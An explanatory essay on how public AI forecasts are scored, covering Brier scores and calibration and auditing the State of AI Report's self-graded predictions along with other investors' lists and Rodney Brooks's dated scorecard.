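# What Recurring Graded Predictions About AI Reveal About the Field's Calibration

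## What calibration means and how a prediction is graded

Graded predictions about artificial intelligence are forecasts that a person or institution publishes on a regular schedule, usually once a year, and later checks in public against what happened. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around expectations of how fast AI will improve. Most of those expectations are never tested, either because nobody wrote them down precisely enough or because nobody went back to check. Forecasters who do go back build up a record, and the practical question is how far that record justifies trusting their next predictions.

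The records come in several kinds. Some annual industry reports include predictions for the coming year, which their writers score in the next edition. Individual researchers and authors keep scorecards of their own predictions, some for dates decades away. Survey teams ask large numbers of AI researchers the same questions every few years or more often. Organisers of forecasting panels question a group repeatedly, often to compare AI experts with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In year-ahead contests, anyone can assign probabilities to a shared list of questions. In public bets, two people who disagree about AI progress stake money on what will happen by a set date. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms combine the running estimates of many traders or volunteers.

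### One prediction, from wording to score

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, gives an example of a well-specified question: whether an AI system will pass 90 percent on MMLU by 2025. MMLU is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks that developers use to score AI systems, and it covers 57 subjects. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 70 percent probability.

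Even this wording is ambiguous. "By 2025" could mean the first day of that year or the last, and a system that a company has tested but not released might or might not count. It is also unclear whose score to use. Sarma and colleagues point out that developers often use nonstandard prompting for the scores they publish, and that outside testers often get substantially lower ones. Many leading models scored within a few points of each other in the high 80s on MMLU, so the choice of score could easily determine the answer.

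After the deadline, a resolver decides what the outcome was, and this decision is called the resolution. In a careful contest, the resolver applies rules that the organisers wrote before anyone made a forecast. On a personal scorecard, the resolver is often the forecaster, who decides by judgment afterwards and may award partial credit, which usually counts as half a hit. A grader might give partial credit here if a model passed 90 percent only in its developer's own tests.

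Once the outcome is a clear yes or no, scoring a prediction is easy. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the squared difference between that number and the stated probability. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. But a single score of 0.49 is not evidence of a bad forecaster, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten.

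### What "accuracy" runs together

The simplest summary of many predictions is the hit rate, the share that the grader judged correct. Its weakness has been notorious among weather forecasters since the 1880s. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing twice-daily tornado forecasts for eighteen regions of the United States, and he claimed an accuracy of 95.6% to 98.6% over the first three months. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists who study how to check forecasts, gives the full count. Of 2,803 forecasts, Finley got 2,708 right, or 96.6%. A critic pointed out that a man who said "no tornado" every time would have got 98.2%. (Meteorologists themselves use "hit rate" for something else, the share of real tornadoes that the forecaster called in advance, and on that measure Finley managed 28 of 51.)

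The critic's rule is a baseline forecast, one that takes no insight to make, such as "no change" or "the trend continues". Skill is the improvement over that baseline. Weather forecasters usually use the long-run average or the latest observation as their baseline. In AI, the quantities being forecast have mostly been rising, so "the trend continues" is much harder to beat than "no change", and the grader's choice between them can determine whether a forecaster looks skilful.

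Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In the standard example, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if about 30 percent of the events he assigns a 30 percent probability actually happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so it can't be judged from a single one.

Directional bias is a tendency to err the same way each time, for example by expecting AI to progress more slowly than it does. To measure it, phrase every statement as an advance ("AI will do X by the deadline") and average the signed gaps between probability and outcome:

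$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability, $o_i$ is the outcome (1 or 0) and $n$ is the number of forecasts. A positive result means the forecaster's probabilities were too high on average, and a negative result means they were too low. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a forecaster can have a bias of zero and still be far off on individual events.

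### The Brier score

The squared gap comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried that scoring systems tempt forecasters into "playing the system", that is, into announcing something other than what they believe. His remedy, in the form now usual for yes-or-no events, is the average

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

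The Brier score runs from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and right, to 1, for one who is always certain and wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's own version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his numbers are twice as large. He applied it to ten actual rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on that doubled scale, while someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

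Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. If someone believes that an event has probability $p$ but reports $q$, the expected score is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. Someone who believes 80% has an expected score of 0.16 if they report 80% and 0.20 if they report 100%. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

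### Twenty events at 80%

Now an invented case. A forecaster lists 20 advances that AI will make by the end of the year and gives each one 80%. Twelve happen. The hit rate is 60%, which sounds respectable. Each of the twelve that happened adds 0.04 to the total and each of the eight that did not adds 0.64, so the Brier score is

$$\frac{12 \times 0.04 + 8 \times 0.64}{20} = 0.28$$

A Brier score of 0.28 is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to every question. A skill score puts this comparison on one scale by dividing the forecaster's Brier score by the baseline's and subtracting the result from one. Here it is 1 − 0.28/0.25, or −0.12, and a negative score means the baseline did better.

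A forecaster who gives twenty events an 80% chance each and sees only twelve happen may have been unlucky. A calibrated forecaster would expect about sixteen to happen, and would see twelve or fewer only about 3% of the time if the outcomes are independent. Overconfidence is therefore the better explanation, but we would still expect about one in thirty calibrated forecasters to have a record this poor.

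A little algebra, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out in full, divides the score into two parts. Put all the forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Let group $g$ hold $n_g$ of the $n$ forecasts, let $p_g$ be the probability stated for them, and let $f_g$ be the share of its events that happened. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_g n_g\left[(p_g - f_g)^2 + f_g(1-f_g)\right]$$

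The invented forecaster has a single group, with 0.8 stated and 0.6 observed. Miscalibration accounts for (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 of the score, and the remaining 0.24 is uncertainty that the forecasts did nothing to remove. If the forecaster had said 60% every time, calibration would have been perfect and the score would have been 0.24, slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Scoring well below 0.24 takes a different ability, telling likely events from unlikely ones and giving them different probabilities. (Meteorologists confusingly call this "resolution" too.) *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) similarly says that a useful forecast should beat the score of someone who states the average frequency every time.

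The Brier score of 0.28 also doesn't show the direction of the errors. In the original list, the forecaster expected sixteen advances and got twelve, a directional bias of +0.2 towards expecting too much. If the list instead had ten statements of the form "AI will do X" and ten of the form "AI will not do Y", all at 80%, the forecaster would implicitly expect ten advances. If six of each kind came true, ten advances would have happened, so the forecaster would be overconfident but have no directional bias. If all ten "will" statements but only two "will not" statements came true, eighteen advances would have happened, a heavy bias towards expecting too little. The hit rate is 60% and the Brier score 0.28 in all three cases.

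### Ranges instead of probabilities

Many forecasts about AI concern a quantity, such as a benchmark score or a company's annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve). A careful forecaster gives a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. The matching test is interval coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of intervals that contain the true value}}{\text{number of intervals}}$$

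A well-calibrated person's 90% intervals should contain the truth about 90% of the time. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% intervals typically contain it about half the time. They asked information technology professionals and university students about both the IT industry and the university, and found the experts on each topic about as overconfident as the novices. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, which cancelled the gain.

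A forecaster can game coverage by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one, which will come out at about 90%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) proposes a score that also penalizes width. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, an interval from $l$ to $u$ scores $2\alpha(u-l)$ plus four times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, where $\alpha$ is 0.1 for a 90% interval. If a benchmark result turns out to be 65, a 90% range of 40 to 60 scores 24, with 4 for its width and 20 for the miss, while a range of 30 to 70 scores 8.

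The two statisticians also simulated three methods of producing 95% intervals, with 100,000 forecasts each. All three methods' intervals contained the true value almost exactly 95% of the time, but their average widths ranged from 3.79 to 5.45. The method with the narrowest average width was not the best, because its intervals shrank to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest.

### Why ten forecasts a year settle little

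An annual list often has about ten items, which is very few for judging calibration. If a calibrated forecaster gives ten events 80% each, six or fewer will happen in about 12% of years, so the 60% that looked bad over twenty events is unremarkable over ten. A forecaster whose "80%" events really happen 60% of the time will still see eight or more of ten come true in about one year in six, and will reasonably think the forecasts were well calibrated. Fifty forecasts give much stronger evidence, since a calibrated forecaster would see thirty or fewer happen only about once in a thousand tries. Ten-item annual lists would take five years to supply fifty forecasts at 80%, and only if every item were given that probability.

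Showing that a forecaster has improved takes even more data, because it means comparing two noisy scores. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions a year, each with a 70% chance of being right. Even with no change in ability, the second year's score will beat the first by two or more nearly one time in four.

Comparing two forecasters is hard even under ideal conditions. In the Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, an employee of the forecasting platform simulated a perfect forecaster and a noisier one on the same yes-or-no questions. With 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, the difference reached statistical significance less than half the time. One reader objected that the gap might not be so large, since the top twenty entrants in a recent Metaculus cup differed by about as much. If so, ordinary differences between forecasters may be easier to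 detect than the simulation suggests, though ten questions would still be too few.

Predictions about AI are also not independent of each other. One strong model can settle questions about coding, mathematics and revenue in the same month, so ten predictions may amount to three or four separate tests. A typical list also mixes topics such as benchmarks, lawsuits and product launches. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that the usual ways of splitting a Brier score into components suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and do not carry over readily to mixed topics. Pooling several years gives a bigger sample but can hide a real change if a forecaster expected too much in the slow years and too little in the fast ones.

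### Lists without probabilities, and safe lists

Many annual lists only contain statements that something will or will not happen, without probabilities. Suppose six of ten predictions come true. If the author privately gave each a 60% chance, the author was perfectly calibrated, but if the author gave each 95%, the author was badly overconfident. The published list is the same in both cases, so its hit rate cannot measure calibration, however many years it runs. A grader can still look for evidence of directional bias by checking whether the misses were mostly things that arrived later than predicted or mostly things that the author ruled out but that happened anyway. A grader can also compare the list with a baseline forecast on the same statements.

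Authors rarely choose their statements at random, and this matters more than the arithmetic. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. An author who gives 97% to "no AGI this year" and to nine equally safe statements, and sees all ten come true, has a hit rate of 100% and a Brier score of 0.0009. The baseline "no change" does just as well, so the author has shown no skill. If AGI did arrive that year and the other nine statements held, the author would have missed the most important event on the list and would still have a Brier score of about 0.095, far better than the 0.25 from giving every statement 50%.

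Forecasts of AGI can't be graded yet because, as Sarma and colleagues note, nobody can evaluate forecasters on an event that has not occurred. They add that calibration on short-range, well-specified questions like the MMLU one may not carry over to long-range, vague ones. A forecaster's record on last year's benchmarks is therefore fair evidence of how well they will predict next year's, but much weaker evidence of how well they can predict a date for AGI in the 2030s or 2040s.

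## Industry reports that score their own predictions

Since 2018 the venture capitalist Nathan Benaich has published the *State of AI Report*, a free annual slide deck on AI research, business, politics and safety. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the authors publicly grade a year later. Eight lists now have grades. A track record is most informative over periods as short as a year, but none of the predictions includes a probability.

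Benaich runs Air Street Capital, which invests between $500,000 and $10 million at a time in AI companies. Ian Hogarth co-wrote the editions from 2018 to 2022, according to the State of AI Report's *Full Reference for LLMs*, and Benaich has been the sole author since. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, the essay that launched the latest edition, names four of his own investments while arguing that robotics is nearing a turning point. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the 2025 edition, mentions that he acknowledges conflicts of interest without specifying them. Benaich therefore grades his own forecasts about an industry he has money in, which doesn't make the grades wrong but is a good reason to check them.

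### How the authors grade

The State of AI Report sets out the rules for its forecasts on its accuracy page. Each forecast is supposed to name an event, a threshold and a deadline. The following year, the report marks it a hit, a partial or a miss and adds a one-line justification. A partial means that the forecast had the right direction but failed a specific condition. For example, the event may have been larger or smaller than forecast, the trend may have come through a different company, or a quantity may have approached the threshold without crossing it. The report publishes a strict hit rate, which counts only full hits, and a second rate that gives half credit for partials. It promises never to edit a forecast's wording after publication. It also advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion", since its authors grade their own forecasts.

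The rules worked well for one forecast in the 2025 edition, which predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases made through AI agents, and that spending on AI-agent advertising would reach $5 billion. Agents did start buying things, and the founder of one company reported about $1 billion a year in transactions. But the report could not establish either figure in the forecast, so it recorded a miss. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean critique of the 2026 edition, calls this the most useful forecast on the list. The numerical threshold made the failure clear, and readers still learned that agent shopping exists but is small.

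Many of the other forecasts are harder to grade, and fewer than a third of the 69 contain a number. In 2018 the authors predicted that a lab in China would make a significant research breakthrough, a forecast so broad that it would probably have come true in any year. They graded it correct because Chinese labs had won a video-recognition contest and trained an image classifier in four minutes.

The time between editions also affects the scores. The 2018 and 2019 editions came out in late June and every later one in October, so the 2019 forecasts had fifteen months to come true instead of twelve. They have the best score of any year, though there were only six of them. One 2025 forecast, that opposition to data centers would sway some of the 2026 midterm elections, was graded in October, before the November vote. The report gave it a partial because data centers had become a campaign issue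 and their critics had won primaries.

### 33 hits in 69 forecasts

These are the authors' own grades. The strict rate counts full hits only.

| Report year | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict rate | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
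| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The sampling error on these totals is large. For the strict rate, the standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52 / 69), or about 6 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 36% to 60%. The half-credit figure has a range of about 47% to 68%. Both ranges are somewhat too narrow, because they treat the 69 forecasts as independent.

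The two hits from the 2025 list look low. At the 53% strict rate of the earlier lists, a list of ten would produce two or fewer hits only about 4% of the time. Either the forecasts were more ambitious or the authors graded more strictly. There is some evidence for stricter grading, because Lee reports that the 2026 edition says the authors judge forecasts with several parts on every condition, not just the easiest one.

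Whether 48% is a good score depends on how likely the events were. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, since most of their forecasts concern unusual events, and that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". Their own list bears this out. Five of the 69 forecasts amount to saying that things will stay as they are:

- Self-driving cars would remain largely in research and development.
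- Deep learning would face no major alternative.
- The chipmaker NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm.
- Global AI governance would not get much beyond voluntary commitments.
- NVIDIA's challengers would make no meaningful dent in its position.

Four of these were hits and the deep-learning one was a partial hit. The other 64 forecasts predicted a change, and 29 were hits, a strict hit rate of 45%.

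One baseline is to answer "no change" to all 69 questions. Whether the published predictions beat it depends on how partials are scored. If partials count as no change, the baseline is right 39 times (57%) and the published predictions score 48%. With half credit for partials, the published predictions score 57% and the baseline 49%.

I would not call that damning, because it takes some knowledge to pick out unlikely events and be right nearly half the time.

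Hardly anyone recorded how unlikely the events looked beforehand, but when the 2025 list came out, one outside commentator asked GPT-5 Pro, a language model, for an expected score. It estimated 3.1 out of ten, which is roughly in line with the list's two hits and five partials.

Without probabilities, the record can't be used to measure calibration. The 48% hit rate could in principle serve as the probability for each forecast on the next list, but it is close to the least informative probability possible. Someone who gave each of the 69 forecasts a 48% chance would have a Brier score of 0.2495, against 0.25 for always saying 50%.

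### Which topics went well

In July 2026 the authors broke down their grades by topic, using half credit, for the forecasts from 2018 to 2024.

| Topic | With half credit | Hits | Partials | Misses | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 75% | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Policy | 67% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Biology | 67% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety | 67% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Media | 67% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
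| Research | 63% | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Hardware | 44% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Geopolitics | 38% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Investment | 38% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The table covers 57 of the 59 forecasts that had grades at the time, omitting a hit on university degrees and a miss on a programming framework. The authors conclude that they predict technologists better than they predict dealmakers and governments. That is plausible, but the numbers are too small to establish it. Industry had seven full hits in ten, while geopolitics and investment together had two in eight. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 15% of the time, and more often after accounting for the authors having picked out the extremes after seeing all nine topics.

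The category labels are also debatable. The report classifies its failed forecast about investment in humanoid robots as industry. Moving it to investment would raise industry's score to 83% and lower investment's to 30%. The 2025 grades lower industry's score to 68% and raise geopolitics' to 43%.

### Checking individual grades

The State of AI Report's public scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027*, lists every forecast with its grade and justification. Few forecasters publish this much. Readers can check whether the evidence fits each forecast's wording, and in several cases it does not.

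The State of AI Report predicted in 2020 that the first language model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, would appear. It later recorded a hit because Microsoft had "demonstrated training of models up to 32 trillion parameters". That shows training can run at that scale, but the justification doesn't identify a finished model, so a partial would fit better.

A 2023 forecast concerned chips for inference, which means running a model after training. On the scorecard, the forecast is that a large AI company "acquires or builds" an inference-focused chip company. The authors graded it a hit because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly raising huge sums and the big cloud companies were designing their own chips, neither of which is an acquisition. A note in the justification adds that the 2024 slide deck had broadened the wording to "acquires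 or builds", so the authors changed the forecast in the same edition in which they graded it, despite promising never to edit the wording. They deserve some credit for disclosing the change, but they now display the broader version as the forecast.

The 2023 State of AI Report also predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, or Spotify's top hits of 2024. The 2024 edition graded this prediction correct because the song "Heart on My Sleeve" "already did this" and another AI song reached number 27 in Germany. If "Heart on My Sleeve" did it before the forecast, it can't count as a correct prediction, and the other song was on neither of the named charts.

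One 2024 forecast was that an app or website made by someone with no coding ability would go viral. The evidence is Formula Bot, a site built with the no-code tool Bubble, which drew 100,000 visitors overnight and made $30,000 in three months. If Formula Bot's traffic surge came before the forecast was published on October 10, 2024, it is not evidence for the forecast. The scorecard gives no dates for the site's traffic or revenue, so a grader who required dated evidence could not award a hit.

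Four more hits have similar problems:

- In 2021 the authors predicted that a small image model would match the record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters. The model they cite reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, so it failed both conditions.
- Another 2021 forecast had AI agents surpassing human performance in rich game environments by means of a particular model design. The justification is that two systems "make progress in this direction".
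- In 2022 they predicted that generative audio tools would attract 100,000 developers. The evidence is that two companies each claimed a million users.
- In 2025 they predicted that a major lab would return to openly releasing frontier models to please the US administration. The releases they cite came from Poolside and NVIDIA, with a promise from Reflection. In his launch essay, Benaich describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

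A hit can also be debatable rather than clearly wrong. In 2022 the State of AI Report predicted more than $100 million of investment in dedicated AI alignment organisations, which work to make AI systems do what people intend. The scorecard cites up to $4 billion for Anthropic in September 2023, while the report's *The Calls We Got Right* cites a $450 million round that May. Either sum easily exceeds $100 million, but it is debatable whether Anthropic, which sells AI models, counts as a dedicated alignment organisation.

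The partial grades are also inconsistent. In October 2024 the authors gave a partial to a forecast that regulators would investigate a generative AI media company over misuse in that year's US election, commenting "Not yet, but there's still time". On the same list, they graded a forecast about a billion-dollar training run as a miss, with the comment "Not quite yet". They gave another partial to a forecast of a major stock-market listing by an AI company because one company had filed for a listing.

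Other grades are too low. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* scored the 2024 list of predictions 5 out of 10, which outside readers called harsh. One thought 7 or 8 would have been defensible. The clearest case is the forecast that early enforcement of the EU's AI Act would turn out softer than expected. The report graded it a partial, but its justification, that the European Commission was phasing in obligations and relying on a voluntary code first, reads like grounds for a hit. The same list includes the doubtful Formula Bot hit, so the outside readers were right about some items and too generous about others.

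### How far the total moves

The table below re-scores the 69 forecasts under four other rules. The doubtful hits are the eight described above, and the two generous partials are the election investigation and the stock-market listing. The three near misses, which the authors describe as early or as right about the trend, are chip access in the US-China trade war, the billion-dollar training run, and Apple's role in on-device AI.

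| Rule | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict rate | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published grades | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |
| First four doubtful hits become misses | 29 | 13 | 27 | 42% | 51% |
| All eight doubtful hits and two generous partials become misses | 25 | 11 | 33 | 36% | 44% |
| Three near misses become partials | 33 | 16 | 20 | 48% | 59% |
| All partials and the three near misses become hits | 49 | 0 | 20 | 71% | 71% |

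The strict rate runs from 36% to 71% depending on the grader, which is wider than the 36% to 60% range expected from sampling error. Regrading four forecasts is enough to move the rate by six points. The harshest rule is a bit unfair, since several of the doubtful hits meet the authors' definition of a partial. If all eight doubtful hits became partials and the two generous partials still counted as misses, the half-credit score would be 50%.

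The published 57% is near the middle of the plausible range, so self-grading does not seem to have inflated it much. But a one-point or five-point difference between this record and another forecaster's means nothing unless the same person graded both.

### What the authors say went wrong

The State of AI Report attributes most of its misses to "timing, more than direction". In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls. The report still counts late predictions as misses, on the grounds that it must be possible for a forecast to be wrong about timing.

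They put the billion-dollar training run in the same category. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. They now write that this happened after the deadline, but they don't name the model or its cost. Outsiders struggle to check claims like this. Looking back over 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated, with "extremely wide uncertainty", that no leading company had carried out a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February. That estimate was of computing power, not cost. Given how much the companies are investing, someone has very probably spent $1 billion on a run by now, but the authors' evidence does not show when.

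The early timing of these forecasts is weak evidence of a bias towards expecting too much. Of the 23 misses, 22 are events that did not happen by the deadline, but nearly all the forecasts take the form "X will happen", which can fail only in that way. With almost no forecasts of the form "X will not happen", the list cannot show whether the forecasters underestimate progress. Many of the misses also concern acquisitions, market values and government decisions, which have little to do with how fast AI improves.

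The one miss of the opposite kind was a 2024 prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as companies struggled to find paying customers. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. Figure raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, fifteen times its valuation nineteen months earlier. Without Figure's round, the 2025 total would still have been up to $2 billion, so the forecast did not fail because of a single deal.

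*Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*, from the State of AI Report, attributes the mistaken prediction to treating two questions as one. The forecasters asked whether the robots would work commercially and assumed that funding would follow the answer. Investors were instead paying for the chance that AI models would turn robots into a general-purpose platform, and they did not wait for customers. The article describes the mistake as underweighting "narrative gravity" in capital markets. This explanation is reasonable, but it came after the fact and would explain a boom in almost anything.

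They also repeatedly pick the right trend but the wrong company. In 2024 they predicted that strong research from Apple would speed up the adoption of personal AI that runs on the user's own device. They had taken Apple's good research papers as evidence that it would ship good products. The State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* argues that the trend arrived, but that small, openly released models from other developers drove it. Apple's upgraded assistant was delayed until 2026, and in January of that year Apple agreed to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a custom model to power it.

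Both cases involve forecasts that combine several claims. If a trend has a 70% chance of arriving and a named company has a 70% chance of leading it, the chance of both is 49%. Forecasters often combine claims because the result is more interesting to read, and then feel unlucky when one of them fails.

### The forecasts for 2027

The 2026 edition contains nine new forecasts, the last of which is just "AGI 2027". Lee rates how easily a grader could settle each one from public information. Four are easy, such as whether Visa or Mastercard introduces a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. Two depend on companies disclosing incidents, including the theft of a frontier model's complete weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Two more are hard because nobody has agreed how to measure the result, such as whether an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after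 a month of customer work.

Lee considers "AGI 2027" impossible to grade because the report doesn't define AGI. A year from now, one reader could declare that AGI has arrived and another that it is far off, and the forecast's wording would not settle the disagreement. In the report's defence, Lee suggests that the line may be more a flourish for its tenth year than a measurement, and that any definition would largely decide the answer in advance. That is true, but a forecaster who chooses a definition can at least be held to it. The report's principle of judging a forecast on every condition can't help here, since this forecast has no conditions.

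### Two other investors' lists

Tomasz Tunguz, another venture capitalist, gave himself 7.85 out of 10 for his 2025 predictions. Tunguz (2025) set easier questions than the *State of AI Report* and graded them more generously, which helps explain why his record looks much better.

He predicted that the largest cloud companies would spend more than $125 billion on data centers. He estimates that they spent $315 billion to $350 billion, and Amazon and Microsoft alone passed the threshold. In the same prediction, he said Broadcom would be the hottest semiconductor stock of the year. Broadcom rose 46% and Micron, another chipmaker, rose 198%, yet he gave himself 0.75 for the two claims together. He gave himself a full point for predicting that payments in stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency, would exceed three times Visa's volume, although his own figure was "nearly 3x". He also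 gave himself a full point for predicting that voice would become a dominant way of using AI, citing its 19% share of engagement with ChatGPT.

He was stricter elsewhere. He predicted that venture funds would raise 20% more money, but they raised about 20% less, and he gave himself half a point only because the other half of the prediction was right. Under the *State of AI Report*'s rules, which count every condition, his list would have about four hits, five partials and one miss, or 6.5 out of ten with half credit for partials and 4 out of ten without it.

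The venture firm Radical Ventures (2025) uses a simpler method, marking each of its ten predictions right or wrong. It scored five out of ten for 2025. The grading was strict when a prediction included a number. The firm had predicted that robotaxis would win at least 10% of the ride-hailing market in five US cities. They reached that share in three and had 8% and 6% in two others, so the firm marked the prediction wrong.

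The firm graded its vague predictions much more leniently. It marked as correct a prediction of "major progress" on AI systems that build better AI systems, while conceding that nobody had yet got the idea to work. It also counted as correct a prediction that Donald Trump and Elon Musk would fall out, with meaningful consequences for AI. The two did fall out, but the firm admits that judging the consequences requires speculation.

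If the robotaxi, self-improvement and Musk predictions were all regraded as partials, Radical Ventures would have three hits, three partials and four misses, or 4.5 out of ten with half credit for partials. The *State of AI Report*'s 2025 list has the same score. Radical Ventures also deserves credit for making one difficult prediction. Readers mocked its forecast of serious efforts to put data centers in space, but by the end of 2025 Google and SpaceX were both pursuing the idea.

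Other firms' reports are even harder to score. Foundation Capital's *Where AI is headed in 2026* answers one earlier prediction with "Not yet" and says another is happening more slowly than expected. A forecaster can defer a miss indefinitely this way. *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?*, from the research firm Forrester, reviews only "some of" the firm's hits and misses, so readers cannot calculate a hit rate.

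## Scorecards kept by individual researchers and authors

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. Investors mostly predict that things will happen, so their forecasts fail when events come late or not at all. Brooks directed MIT's AI lab and has founded several robot companies, one of which has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He promised to review his predictions every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will have just turned 95.

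### A date that can only fail early

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) dates his predictions with three labels. NET 2028 means "no earlier than" 2028, BY 2027 means by that year, and NIML, "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. As each date passes, he colors it to show whether the prediction was accurate, too pessimistic (the event came sooner than he said) or too optimistic (it came later), and adds a comment. He gives no probabilities and has never changed the wording of the original predictions.

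A "no earlier than" (NET) date is wrong only if the event happens before it. Brooks gave NET 2028 to a robot that can help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. He is right whether a company first sells one in 2028, in 2060 or never. Those outcomes imply very different speeds of progress, but he gets the same grade for each.

Of the 53 dates in his tables, 36 are NET, six are NIML, ten are BY, and one is a bare year. He can be wrong on the 42 NET and NIML dates only if the technology arrives sooner than he predicted. A forecaster who always said "no change" would make the same call on all 42, so these dates can't show any skill over that baseline.

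Brooks's predictions do show skill relative to those of the people he was arguing with. He keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true by then. A forecast of no change would also have beaten the executives, but that was an unpopular forecast in 2018. Readers told Brooks he was horribly pessimistic for predicting that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027.

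The electric car prediction shows how little a correct NET date reveals about the forecaster's expectations. The prediction was that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales NET 2027, and their share in 2025 was less than 8.5%. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, posted in mid-2026, Brooks (2026) called the date "a solid prediction" and, in the next sentence, probably "wildly optimistic". Both descriptions are fair, since he was right that the 30% mark would not come before 2027 but had imagined it coming far sooner than now seems likely. He also called his dates for people on Mars, NET 2032 and NET 2036, "wildly optimistic", and he expects to check both off as "not wrong" when the time comes.

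For five events he gave both a NET and a BY date, so the event could come too early or too late, and he was often too optimistic. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and he thinks it arrived in 2023. He predicted that regular suborbital tourist flights, more than one a week, would begin between 2022 and 2026. They will miss that window, because one of the two companies in the business is building new vehicles and the other has paused its flights for two years. He expected some major city to ban human drivers from a large area between 2027 and 2031, and he now calls the later date "in grave danger".

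### Seven early grades

Brooks retired the tables in his mid-2026 post because few dates were left. He graded seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 before they fell due. Six were "no earlier than" dates, and he marked all six as right. The other was a "by 2026" date for suborbital flights, which he got wrong. Of the 19 predictions still open, none is due before 2030, and five are marked "not in my lifetime."

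Grading early looks low-risk here, though it is usually a bad idea because it lets a forecaster claim a win before the outcome is known. He had predicted that a robot able to carry a package from a vehicle to inside the front door would arrive no earlier than 2028, and eight years later nobody had plausibly demonstrated one. For the prediction to fail, a company would have had to go from no demonstration to a deployed product within 18 months. His electric car prediction would have failed only if the electric car share had more than tripled within the year.

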